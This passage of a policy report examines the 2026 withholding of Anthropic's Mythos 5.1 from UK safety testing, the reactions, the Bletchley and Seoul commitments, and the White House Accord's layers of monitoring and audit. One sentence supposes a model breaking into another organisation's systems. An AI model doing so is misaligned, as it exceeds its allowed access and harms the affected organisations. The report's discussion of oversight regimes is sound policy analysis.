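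The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the UK institute models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work but gave no official explanation. It is unclear whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1. Work on the older model continued, and on 23 October Anthropic published its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report from the institute.

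### Whether this was the first major model withheld

The Financial Times reported that no major model had previously been kept from the UK institute before launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) made the narrower claim that the institute had never before been left out of early tests of Anthropic's models. Earlier reports contradict both claims if a model counts as withheld whenever the institute did not get it in time.

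| Model | Release | Early access for the UK institute | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None (reported) | Anthropic and the institute had not yet worked out how to do early tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None, but Google shared it after release | Google's own timing |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None (reported) | The US government's wish to go first |

British MPs had also complained in May 2024 that the institute could not get some developers' models. The Financial Times was probably comparing Mythos 5.1 with later practice. By 2026 Anthropic had a memorandum with the British government and had given the institute both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 can defensibly be called the first known case in which a company that regularly gave the institute its leading models withheld one that American organisations were already using.

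The consequences were also worse than in 2024, when the institute could test Claude 3 as soon as Anthropic put it on sale. Anthropic did not put Mythos 5.1 on general sale, so the institute could not buy access and test it a few weeks late.

### The reactions in Britain and the United States

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic", mentioned the recent test of GPT-6 Astra, and added that no country could tackle these risks alone. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so a public quarrel would have been unwise, and the mild response is weak evidence of how worried ministers were.

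Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, was quoted in The Next Web calling the report "just the start of what is to come". He thought it unserious to build a British AI strategy around the institute for more than two years. He thinks Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against his forecast, but Washington closed the channel with only a request and could make another.

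Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the case a "worrying precedent" and argued that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If he is right, American officials also put themselves at a disadvantage by excluding it, because they would have to rely on their own tests and the company's, and might miss a fault that British testers would have found.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could probably require a test before a company sells a model in Britain. Such a law would have been little use for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, and it could not easily override American export controls. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation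 of online speech and suggested that Britain might get American software sooner without it, though no American official is known to have given that reason.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

### The case under the Bletchley and Seoul texts

Anthropic did not breach the Bletchley statement, which gave Britain no right to test an American model. The statement did include a plan for sharing test results, which Britain could have cited to ask Washington for its test results if Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 to British customers. The text offered little support for such a request while only American organisations had the model.

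The June 2023 promise of priority access, as Sunak worded it, gives Britain stronger grounds for complaint. An institute still waiting for a model that American companies are already using does not have priority in any ordinary sense. But a promise made to a taskforce in 2023 may not cover every later model.

Britain has little to complain of under the Seoul text either. If American agencies tested the model and received the detail that Anthropic kept from the public, the company could satisfy paragraphs I and VII without telling the British anything. Paragraph VIII did not oblige it to explain why it had left out a particular government. An explanation would have been in the spirit of that paragraph, but the company gave none, and reporters had to piece the story together from anonymous officials.

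The Seoul commitments left Anthropic and OpenAI free to inform the UK institute as well as their home government, and the US government asked them to give up that choice temporarily. The request did not breach the commitments, which bind only companies, but it shows that a home government can limit what a company would otherwise be willing to share.

### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

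Five days after the Politico report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

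- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three.

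As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers requires a company to inform a government, and reports go no further than the board. A company could discover that its model had broken into another organisation's systems, repair the fault, tell its directors and comply with the accord without informing any government. A government institute could perhaps serve as the outside evaluator, but a private auditor would also meet the requirement.

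The accord commits companies to more internally than the White House pledge does, because the pledge's forum duty requires no audit, but it commits them to less in their dealings with government. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which resembles the 2023 forum duty. They intended to keep the earlier pledge until regulation replaced it, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements, so it cannot have ended that pledge.

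Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description is more accurate because the signatories left room for later laws or regulations.

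On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The accord had left out this information. The table compares what the four American measures of 2026 would give the US government.

| Measure | What the government would receive | Whether a company can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Access to models with strong hacking abilities, up to 30 days before the first partners get them | Yes, on paper |
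| Anthropic's promises, 30 June | Early access, notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication | Anthropic made them itself, soon after the export controls |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No reports, as far as is known | Yes |
| Task force announcement, 9 October | Reports of security incidents | Apparently not, though the legal basis is unclear |

Only Anthropic's promises clearly cover ordinary attempts to defeat safeguards, and they bind no other company. The task force's demand, like the state laws, concerns incidents and would not necessarily cover a dangerous ability that a developer found in its own tests.
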